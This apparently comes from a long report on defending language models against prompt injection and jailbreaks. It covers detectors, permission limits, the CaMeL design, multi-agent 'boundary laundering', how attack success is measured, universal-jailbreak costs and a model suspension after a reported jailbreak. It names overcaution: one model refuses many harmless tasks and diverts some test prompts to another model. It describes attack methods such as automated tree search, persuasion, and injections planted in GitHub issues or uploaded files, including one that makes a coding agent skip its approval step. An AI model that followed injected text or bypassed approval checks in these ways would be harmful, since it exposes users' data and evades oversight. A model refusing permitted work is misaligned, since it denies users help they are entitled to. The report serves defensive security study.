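| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

The newest models did far better than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is less impressive, because the model completes only about a quarter of its ordinary tasks and probably fails at many of the attacker's tasks too. The results also reflect everything the companies did to their models, so they do not isolate the effect of ranking instructions.

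Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result of zero for GPT-5.5 does not mean the model is immune. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and in large tests where attackers could adapt to the model, they have broken every leading model evaluated.

OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that attempts injections, observes the result and tries again. OpenAI found its earlier models highly vulnerable to these attacks, then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which the company describes as much more robust. This training should help most against the kinds of attack that GPT-Red can find.

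Caution can also make a model less useful. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, so it completed fewer of them than the much older GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that Fable 5 associated the benchmark's environment with attacks. If so, the problem may be smaller in real use.

Even a perfect ranking of instructions would also fail to prevent attacks that contain no instructions. In July 2026, researchers at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft described "agent data injection", in which the attacker falsifies facts that an agent relies on, such as who sent a message or what a button does. The agent keeps working on its user's task and obeys no one it shouldn't, but the false information leads it to make the wrong choice.

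### Detectors

A detector is a classifier that checks text for injections before the main model acts on it. The software can then block the text or warn the user. Some tools instead remove the suspected instruction and pass on the rest, which preserves more of the document but may delete something the user needed. All of these methods depend on injections being recognisably different from harmless text, and on that difference being the same in use as in training.

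Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested the second assumption. They trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts, a mix of jailbreaks, injections and harmless text, then tested them on similar prompts and on three unfamiliar collections. They also tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf product, without retraining it. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models trained as classifiers.

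| Test collection | Word frequencies | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 62.5% | 95.7% | 94.5% | 27.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary ones | 27.8% | 58.3% | 52.2% | 20.6% |
| Injections and harmless prompts that resemble them | 54.5% | 34.8% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Standard injections | 15.5% | 30.8% | 29.3% | 33.3% |

No detector was best on every test. LLM Guard had the highest catch rate on standard injections but caught almost nothing when the harmless prompts contained suspicious-looking words. With a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, it caught none of the attacks in that collection. A detector that mostly counts words did better on that collection than RoBERTa, which had been excellent on familiar data. DeBERTa averaged 60.0%, but its results varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

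A company therefore can't choose a detector from its score on somebody else's benchmark. A security team's assistant reads many harmless documents about attacks and would need a detector that doesn't mistake them for injections, while a travel agency's assistant might do well with a different one. Akinrele and Gowda also built a score from explicit signs of injection, such as text that claims to come from the developer. The score lets an operator see why the system flagged a prompt, and combining it with a language model brought small gains in some settings.

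Their tests used separate prompts instead of the long pages and tool results that agents read, so the percentages may not apply to agents, but agents certainly need to limit false alarms too. An assistant that reads 200 harmless documents a day would block ten of them at a 5% false-alarm rate and two at 1%, and many users would turn it off.

Willison objects to detectors even when they perform much better than this. Vendors advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 employees and the detector has an independent 95% chance of stopping each copy, about 50 will still reach an assistant. One may be enough to steal a document that the whole company can read. The objection is strongest when a single miss could do serious harm. A detector that stops most injections is still useful as one layer among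 several, and it can alert a security team to an attack in progress.

### Limited permissions and human approval

Marking, training and detection all try to stop the model from following injected instructions. Limiting the model's permissions reduces the harm if it follows them anyway. The most direct way to do this is to remove one of Willison's conditions.

| What the developer removes | What an injection could still do | What the user gives up |
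|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Distort answers; misuse the remaining tools | Help with personal email and files |
| Untrusted content | Nothing by this route | Web pages, incoming email and shared documents |
| Every way to send data out | Distort answers; change or delete files | Sending messages, posting, and following links |

A developer can make these cuts for each task instead of for the whole product. An agent might read the web in one session and private files in another, with nothing carried between them.

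Companies often grant more access than a task needs. In July 2026, Noma Security reported that an issue filed by a stranger could make GitHub's automated agents copy private code into a public comment. The attack worked if the organisation had let the agent read all its code, public and private. An agent that could read only the public project would have had no private code to copy.

It can be hard to find every route by which data can leak. Atlassian's Rovo assistant works with company documents and project records. The security firm PromptArmor reported in August 2026 that an uploaded file could make Rovo send internal data to an outside server even with its web search turned off. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, can also leave a route open. If the sandbox permits email, the agent can still leak data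 in an email that looks normal.

Another option is to let the agent prepare a risky action but require a person to approve it. This keeps the agent more useful than removing the tool would, but takes the user's time. Approval works only if the software actually requests it and the person can tell what they are approving. Grok sent data without asking for approval. Intezer and Kodem Security showed that a web page could make the agent in Kiro, an Amazon tool for programmers, change its own settings and run an attacker's code without triggering the approval step. Amazon has fixed this.

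Users can also turn approval off. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in the browser, asks before acting by default, but users can let it act without asking. Manifold Security reported in July 2026 that another browser extension could trigger tasks involving the user's email and calendar. The user would see a request for approval in the default mode, but the tasks ran without one in the other mode. Asking for approval too often pushes people towards the less safe mode, so it makes sense for developers to save requests for actions that are hard to undo or that send data to someone new.

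### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

A fixed set of permissions treats every use of a tool alike, so an agent that can email a colleague can also email a stranger. A more precise approach is to decide, before the agent reads anything untrusted, which actions the task requires.

Willison had proposed dividing an agent into two models, one that chooses actions and one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, a design from 2025, turns that idea into a working system. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of Monday's meeting and email a summary to Priya. The work proceeds as follows:

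1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the result to Priya.
2. A separate piece of ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them under a name, and the planning model never sees their contents.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
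4. Before sending the email, the software checks where the summary came from and whether the developer's policy allows Priya to receive it.

An instruction hidden in the notes, telling the model to email the notes to a competitor, may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no email tool. The planning model has already written its program, which contains no such step. This restores much of the protection that a parameterised query gives a database, because the untrusted text can fill a slot in a command but can't rewrite the command.

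Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can take only actions that a plan based on trusted information allows. In their tests on five models, running each agent under CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, or about nine successes in 4,745 attempts. CaMeL was also much more secure than spotlighting or sandwiching in earlier tests on the original AgentDojo.

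#### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL made the agents considerably less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

Much of the difficulty comes from planning without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result and work out how to use it, but CaMeL's planning model has to write the program first. The system therefore needed a description of the format of every tool's results to work reasonably well. Some requests are hard to plan in advance. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from the landlord requires, the right actions depend on text that the planning model must not read.

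Whether CaMeL's security justifies the loss of usefulness depends on the model and the stakes. GPT-5.5 resisted all the benchmark's attacks without CaMeL, so in this experiment adding CaMeL made it less useful with no measured benefit. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model would be protection against attacks outside the benchmark, since CaMeL doesn't rely on recognising attacks. That protection may matter much more to a bank than to someone asking for recipes.

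#### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL controls which actions an agent takes more firmly than it controls the content of those actions. In the meeting example, an injection could still make the quarantined model give Priya a false summary. Untrusted text can also affect which of several planned steps the program takes. If the plan is to accept an invitation when the calendar is free and decline it otherwise, someone who can alter the calendar can influence the answer, though they can't add a third option.

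Policies on who may receive which data can prevent some of the remaining harm. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without these policies, so the results apply only to the choice of actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes a further weakness in the restricted form of Python used to write the plans. Some features of Python make it difficult to prove where information can flow, so the paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

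The protection can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read a database where the researchers had planted an injection. A coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a third agent, which sent notifications. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted as it crosses from one agent to another. It explains every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark.

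They also proved that the problem occurs in any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted text, provided that users can ask an agent to use any of its tools and to pass the result of one tool to another. If the agent that reads the untrusted text has an agent below it, some request will make it pass the text down as an instruction. If it has an agent above it, that agent can receive the text and send it back down in a second instruction. Either way, untrusted text can influence a plan, even though every agent is secure by itself.

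The proposed defence, multi-CaMeL, separates communication between agents into two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The software blocks any plan that puts anything from a tool's result into the instruction channel. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. On AssetOpsBench, the defence reduced usefulness by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

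### Whether injection can be fixed

The argument that injection can't be fully fixed is that language models read instructions and data as the same kind of text, that no amount of training makes them distinguish the two with certainty, and that agents have to read untrusted text to be useful.

The first premise is true of current models, and David C based his forecast for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on it. Even a future model that processed instructions and data separately would still have to judge which of a document's instructions its user wanted it to follow.

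The evidence for the second premise is good but falls short of proof. Training has reduced the success rate of known attacks from over a third on GPT-4.1 to nearly zero on the newest models, and nobody has shown that the rate must stay above some minimum. But a test cannot include every possible wording, and attackers choose the wordings that work, so developers cannot show that the remaining risk is zero.

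The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. An agent has to read untrusted text, but the part of the agent that chooses actions often doesn't. CaMeL uses this difference, and its protection doesn't require the model to be certain about anything. For tasks that can be planned in advance, a developer can stop untrusted text from adding actions even if the text completely fools the model that reads it. The premise holds for tasks where the next action depends on what the agent has just read, such as fixing a fault that a stranger has described.

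In December 2025, OpenAI took a position close to the NCSC's when it wrote about protecting its Atlas browser. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), and said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The comparison suggests managing prompt injection indefinitely, as banks manage fraud. This is reasonable for a browser agent, which gains the least from planning ahead because it has to react to whatever page it meets.

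Ars Technica goes further and argues that because models can't solve the root cause, developers can only build guardrails against particular harmful actions. It compares this to putting a barrier around a dangerous bend instead of banking the road. The argument fits the repeated fixes to Copilot but overlooks designs that change the underlying system. David C's advice to limit what a confused model can do rests on much the same diagnosis but leaves room for such designs.

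The pessimists are therefore right that models can be fooled, but as their critics say, a fooled model need not lead to a theft. The two sides still disagree about how much useful work the safer designs allow. Stronger models lost less utility under CaMeL, which suggests that these designs will allow more work as models get better at planning. Even then, false summaries and poisoned facts will remain a problem, because they do harm without adding any action to the plan.

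These designs also depend on someone controlling the whole system. A company that builds an assistant can decide what input its planning model receives, but a person who connects a chatbot to an inbox, a web browser and a file store, each from a different supplier, can quickly meet all three of Willison's conditions, and no single supplier can prevent it. Willison advises such users to avoid combining the three.

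## How resistance is measured, and whether it can be complete

Most of the percentages given so far for jailbreaks and injections are attack success rates, meaning the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result, as judged by a stated rule. The tester has to choose the harmful requests, what counts as an attempt and who judges the answers. Each choice can change the rate several-fold even if the model stays the same.

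*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to malware. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an AI model without refusal training to carry out the attacks, with no human expert involved. The attacks fell into four families. In tree search, the attacking model develops several versions of a request and keeps the promising ones. In iterative rewriting, it revises a request after each refusal. Persuasion adds a justification to the request and makes no further adjustment, and fixed disguises change the form of the request by a set rule.

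### Requests, attempts and judges

Guardrails protect some subjects better than others, so the choice of requests affects how models compare. Franco ran tree search and persuasion attacks on all three models. Cybersecurity attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.3% against Fable 5, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Across all ten categories, the ratio was only about 2 to 1. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, where 21.7% of attempts succeeded. A test made up only of cybersecurity requests would greatly overstate Fable 5's general advantage over Opus 4.8.

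Success rates depend on what counts as an attempt, which can be one message or a long search. Franco counted each tree search as one attempt, however many messages it sent, but counted six disguises of the same request as six attempts. The disguises succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 (0.17%). Even if each success came from a different request, an attacker who tried every disguise would have got answers to only about 1% of the requests. Tree search succeeded on 8.5%, so it was at least eight times as effective per request, whereas comparing the published rates directly gives a factor of 50.

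The simplest judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success. Helm and colleagues used one with a list of 30 phrases, alongside a language model that read the answers. Across 79 models, the two judges' success rates correlated at 0.86, so they largely agreed on which models were weakest. The rates themselves could still differ, because a phrase search also counts a polite change of subject as a success.

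Franco used a fast scorer to flag possible successes and then had five models from different companies judge each flagged answer. An attempt counted only if at least four of them found the answer harmful. The judges varied widely in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 20.0% of the flagged answers harmful, while GPT-6 Astra Pro found 66.5% harmful. These are the success rates for tree search and persuasion combined, under each possible rule:

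| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 2 | 9.9% | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| At least 3 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 (the study's rule) | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 did best under every rule. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough, but better when at least three had to agree. The first version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), required a majority of three judges, one of which confirmed nearly everything. Under that rule, the strongest attack succeeded 11.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. With the five-judge panel, the rates fell to 8.5% and 5.0%.

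The panel could remove false alarms but not recover jailbreaks the fast scorer had missed, so the true jailbreak rates may be higher. Judges also have to read the whole answer. In a small sample that Franco read by hand, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker wanted.

Testers also need to know which model answered each prompt. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 after its launch, because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. A tester who didn't notice the switch would attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

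### Repeated tries

A success rate per attempt understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 100 tries at 1% each, this gives the 63% chance mentioned earlier, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once passes 50% on the 69th try.

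Real tries are not independent, so the same average success rate can correspond to very different risks. If one harmful request in 100 always gets an answer and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who repeats a randomly chosen request 100 times has a 1% chance of success, instead of the 63% that independent tries would give. Rewording a request may not help much either, because similar wordings tend to fail for the same reason.

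Franco's results fit this pattern. Tree search had up to three steps, and just over half of its successes came at the first (247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1). If every step had the same small chance of success, the first would have produced only about a third. Some requests were apparently easy to jailbreak, and further searching helped less with the rest.

Other kinds of dependence between attempts can help the attacker, who may learn from each refusal and have a better chance on the tenth try than on the first. Monitoring has the opposite effect, because a provider that closes an account after 20 suspicious requests prevents the next 80. The formula is therefore best used as a warning about small percentages. Estimating the real risk requires tests that let attackers keep trying against a service that responds as it would in ordinary use.

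### Automated attacks on three Claude models

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The iterative attacks covered only part of the request set, and a smaller part for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, so those two figures are less comparable than the others.

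Fixed disguises had almost stopped working. In 2023, Wei and colleagues obtained harmful answers from GPT-4 to 34% of requests written in a text encoding. The tests used different models and requests, but the drop suggests that developers have covered many of the unusual forms that early safety training missed. Attacks that change the apparent purpose of a request are harder to train against, because another user may state the same purpose truthfully.

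Persuasion succeeded 18 times as often against the newest model, Fable 5.1, as against Fable 5. Franco had replaced the attacking model between the two rounds, so a more persuasive attacker may explain part of the increase. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Fable 5.1 resisted some attacks better. On child safety, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. An update can evidently strengthen a guardrail in one area and weaken it in another, which is a reason to repeat the tests for every version.

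Fable 5 also declined to answer much more often, giving a non-empty reply to 56.1% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates against all three models (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1). Franco concludes that Fable 5's apparent advantage against tree search came largely from declining to answer.

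Fable 5's stricter guardrails are a real advantage if the requests they decline are harmful, but less of one if they also decline many harmless requests, which the study did not measure. The models also answered different sets of requests, which weakens the comparison among answered requests. Those that got past Fable 5's guardrails may have been unusually well disguised.

The attacks produced 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, which faced only two of the four attack families. Franco describes the models as "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is true for an attacker who will accept any harmful answer, but not for one who needs particular answers. If someone needs five specific pieces of help and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of obtaining all five is about one in three million.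 A universal jailbreak raises that chance, because if it works on one request it is likely to work on the others.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

The research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from four companies in July 2026 with requests for help with attacks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

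The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 known techniques. They used software to pick the components of 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, then ran those that still worked at least half the time on the full set of requests.

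| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are roughly what the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one, however, and ten jailbreaks built around the same idea are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate:

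cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts needed to test each attack

This version assumes that the attacker screens attacks cheaply before testing them thoroughly, and it discounts near-duplicates. The estimated cost is then $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Gemini's cost is therefore below $300 only under the simpler calculation. Neither estimate includes wages or the cost of building FAR.AI's software. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

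The random search found no universal biology jailbreak of Grok or Gemini, though both models were weak in other areas. Expert attacks had found ten biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 but found none of Grok 4.5.

The figure of $14,000 for the two stronger models is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. An attacker facing that rate would need to try about 330 attacks on average, and the researchers estimated the cost of such a search. The bound applies only to random searches through their collection of attacks, so someone with a better method might pay much less.

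FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) leaves out attacks that observe the model's responses and adapt, because they would have cost too much to run at the leaderboard's scale. These can be the most effective attacks on well-defended models, so it calls its results "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

People checked 600 answers and found that the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so Grok and Gemini may have had more universal jailbreaks than the table shows. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the prices are for getting a model to comply, whether or not its answer would lead to a working weapon.

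A developer's own tests and an outside group's tests can give very different results for the same product. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Yet none of FAR.AI's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. OpenAI appears to have measured the model's own refusals, whereas FAR.AI attacked the whole service, in which classifiers can block answers the model would otherwise give. The requests also differed, and a developer can fill its tests with attacks it already knows are hard to resist.

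### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in partnership with their developers, measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first system's biology guardrails using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's guardrails took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

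Unlike FAR.AI's random search, this method lets a skilled person study the system and change tactics. The institute counts a jailbreak as successful only if it extracts forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without guardrails. By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

Protection varied by provider and by topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, the head of the UK AI Security Institute's red team (the group that simulates attacks) said that one provider's latest model might take 30 minutes to break and another's five hours. The same model could also be much weaker on other topics than on biology. More capable models were not generally more resistant. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute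 attributes strong guardrails mainly to the effort a company puts into them.

The institute later tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity guardrails and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the guardrails, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in its tests that summer. The updates may have helped, but FAR.AI also excluded the adaptive attacks that experts can use, so its result does not show that experts would have failed.

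Expert hours are an imperfect measure of resistance because they depend on who the experts are and what they learned from earlier systems. A single successful attack also gives little idea of how much the time would vary. Automated tools could reduce the hours needed without any change in the guardrails. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team sending a model thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for a lethal mixture. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

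### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

The public evidence on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is unusually detailed, covering both how well they resist attacks and the drawbacks of that resistance. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples, including translated and reworded versions, so that they learn to recognise a subject in many forms.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the first system with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the prompts' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

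People also attacked the system. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak of an early prototype, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved, practical version to the public for a week and challenged participants to make it answer eight forbidden questions. Four participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

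Cunningham and colleagues' successor system wrongly refused far fewer requests than the first and needed much less compute to run. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The trials of the two systems used different people and rules, so their hours can't be compared exactly. The drop in wrongful refusals is easier to interpret. It also matters for security, because a developer can keep a classifier switched on if it uses little compute and rarely blocks legitimate requests.

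These results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where few ordinary users ask anything close to what is forbidden. Even there, the boundary can be hard to draw because, as Anthropic points out, researchers working on a treatment sometimes have to produce the dangerous compound that causes the disease. In cybersecurity, where many requests are dual-use, the same method produces either more wrongful refusals or more misses.

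### Attackers who adapt

A defence may do well in its developers' tests because the attackers in those tests never learned how it worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. In the original tests, attacks on most of the defences had success rates close to zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a separate competition with over 500 participants, people defeated every defence tested.

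This is strong evidence against trusting a low success rate from a fixed set of attacks, but weaker evidence about complete commercial services, because the researchers mostly tested individual defences and gave their attacks a lot of computing power. A commercial provider can combine several layers, watch for repeated failures and close accounts. The researchers could also concentrate on one defence at a time, which real attackers can do only if they can identify or copy it.

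The result of an adaptive test is hard to interpret without a stated attack budget, because a defence that fails after ten attempts is much weaker than one that fails after a million. Testers should also report how much the attackers knew and whether the provider could respond during the test. Retesting old attacks remains useful for catching fixes that have stopped working. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier tests and then ran new automated attacks.

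### Whether complete resistance is impossible

Several formal arguments support Anthropic's view that full robustness is probably impossible, but each depends on assumptions about the model or the guardrail.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one. Training can make the second writer unlikely, but the model shifts towards whichever writer better fits the text it has read. Let α be the initial probability of the badly behaved writer. Suppose each new sentence of the prompt is r times as likely to come from that writer as from the other. After n sentences, the odds in favour of bad behaviour are

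α / (1 − α) × rⁿ

If α is one in a million and r is 2, the odds are about even after 20 sentences. Reducing α to one in a billion raises that number to only about 30. On these assumptions, a long enough prompt can always defeat training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it.

The result does not apply if training removes the badly behaved part completely, or if no prompt can separate the two writers. Nobody has shown that real models are mixtures of this kind. The proof also covers only the model itself, whereas a service can limit the length of a conversation or use a classifier to stop it. Drift in long conversations suggests that the theory is at least partly right, but it can't be used to predict how long a conversation would have to be to break a particular product.

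Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filtering program can correctly decide for every possible text whether its meaning is permitted. A forbidden answer can appear in a form that only the user knows how to read, or the user can assemble it from several answers that are each harmless.

This argument rules out a filter that makes no mistakes, but not one whose only mistakes are blocking harmless text. A filter could reject every text it does not understand. A service that refuses every request resists every jailbreak but is useless. Complete resistance therefore conflicts with complete usefulness, and the practical question is how much usefulness a service must give up to reach a given level of resistance. A filter that checks one answer at a time also cannot prevent someone from combining harmless answers into something harmful, however strict it is about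 each.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that use less computing power than the model they protect. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, they prove that for some models no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the model has enough computing power to uncover the harmful content and the filter does not. This formalizes the problem that small classifiers have with requests they cannot decode. The proof shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that every deployed model is one. Anthropic's probe partly avoids the difficulty because it reads the large model's activations.

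The formal results thus don't rule out a useful model that resists every attack anyone has the resources to carry out. Test results give more reason for doubt. The UK institute broke every system covered by its 2025 report, and defences that had looked nearly perfect failed when retested with adaptive attacks. Franco's automated attacks got harmful answers from all three Claude models. FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is the best contrary evidence, but its tests excluded the strongest kinds of attack. Nobody has shown that a widely useful model resists all jailbreaks, and no finite test could show this.

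#### Whether raising the cost is enough

The usual reply is that guardrails do not need to be perfect. Locks and safes are useful although experts can open them, because they deter some thieves and delay others until somebody notices. Anthropic similarly aims to make jailbreaks laborious and to find the serious ones before criminals do. The fortyfold rise in expert effort shows that developers can make jailbreaking much harder. Even some sceptics have moved in this direction. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, as having been fairly pessimistic until recently about effective defences against dangerous misuse.

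The protection a given cost provides depends on the attacker. A $14,000 cost would stop most curious teenagers but few governments, and it might not stop a criminal group that expects to earn millions. Expertise also matters, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its specialists to develop a similar attack.

Sharing a jailbreak weakens the argument, because only the first attacker pays to discover it. If a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 1,000 people use it, the average cost is $14. The defence then depends on how quickly the provider notices and fixes the flaw. Wide sharing makes detection more likely, so an attacker with a valuable jailbreak has a reason to keep it private, which limits how many people benefit.

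Attackers can also choose another model. FAR.AI argues that the whole field's security depends heavily on its weakest capable models. In its tests, the price differed by more than a hundredfold between products available in the same month. Strong guardrails on Fable 5 do little to prevent a harm that Grok 4.5 can also help with. Such guardrails matter most for abilities that only the strongest models have.

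In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cybersecurity abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Users can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals and switch off any classifiers around it. In its 2025 report, the institute treats strong guardrails on the leading models as a way to gain time, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". During those months, software companies can repair flaws and governments can prepare for the new capability. Making attacks more difficult is therefore enough only for harms that companies and governments can make less dangerous before the same ability becomes available without guardrails.

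## How serious a jailbreak is: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Developers can't prevent every jailbreak, so they and governments have to decide which ones are serious. In June 2026 they had no agreed way to do this. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch because of one reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The dispute that followed was largely about whether to judge a jailbreak by what it has produced or by the abilities the guardrails block.

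### From launch to withdrawal

The government already distrusted Anthropic. The two had quarrelled over military uses of Claude, and then over access to Mythos. In April, Anthropic had offered the first Mythos model to 12 US companies through Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations find and fix flaws in their own software. The government later approved a list of 111 more organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic then added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

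Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing the new model that week. Its researchers used open-source programs with known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused a direct request but complied with a reworded one. It identified some of the flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

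Amazon reported this to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of every leading model were a concern. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that one of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

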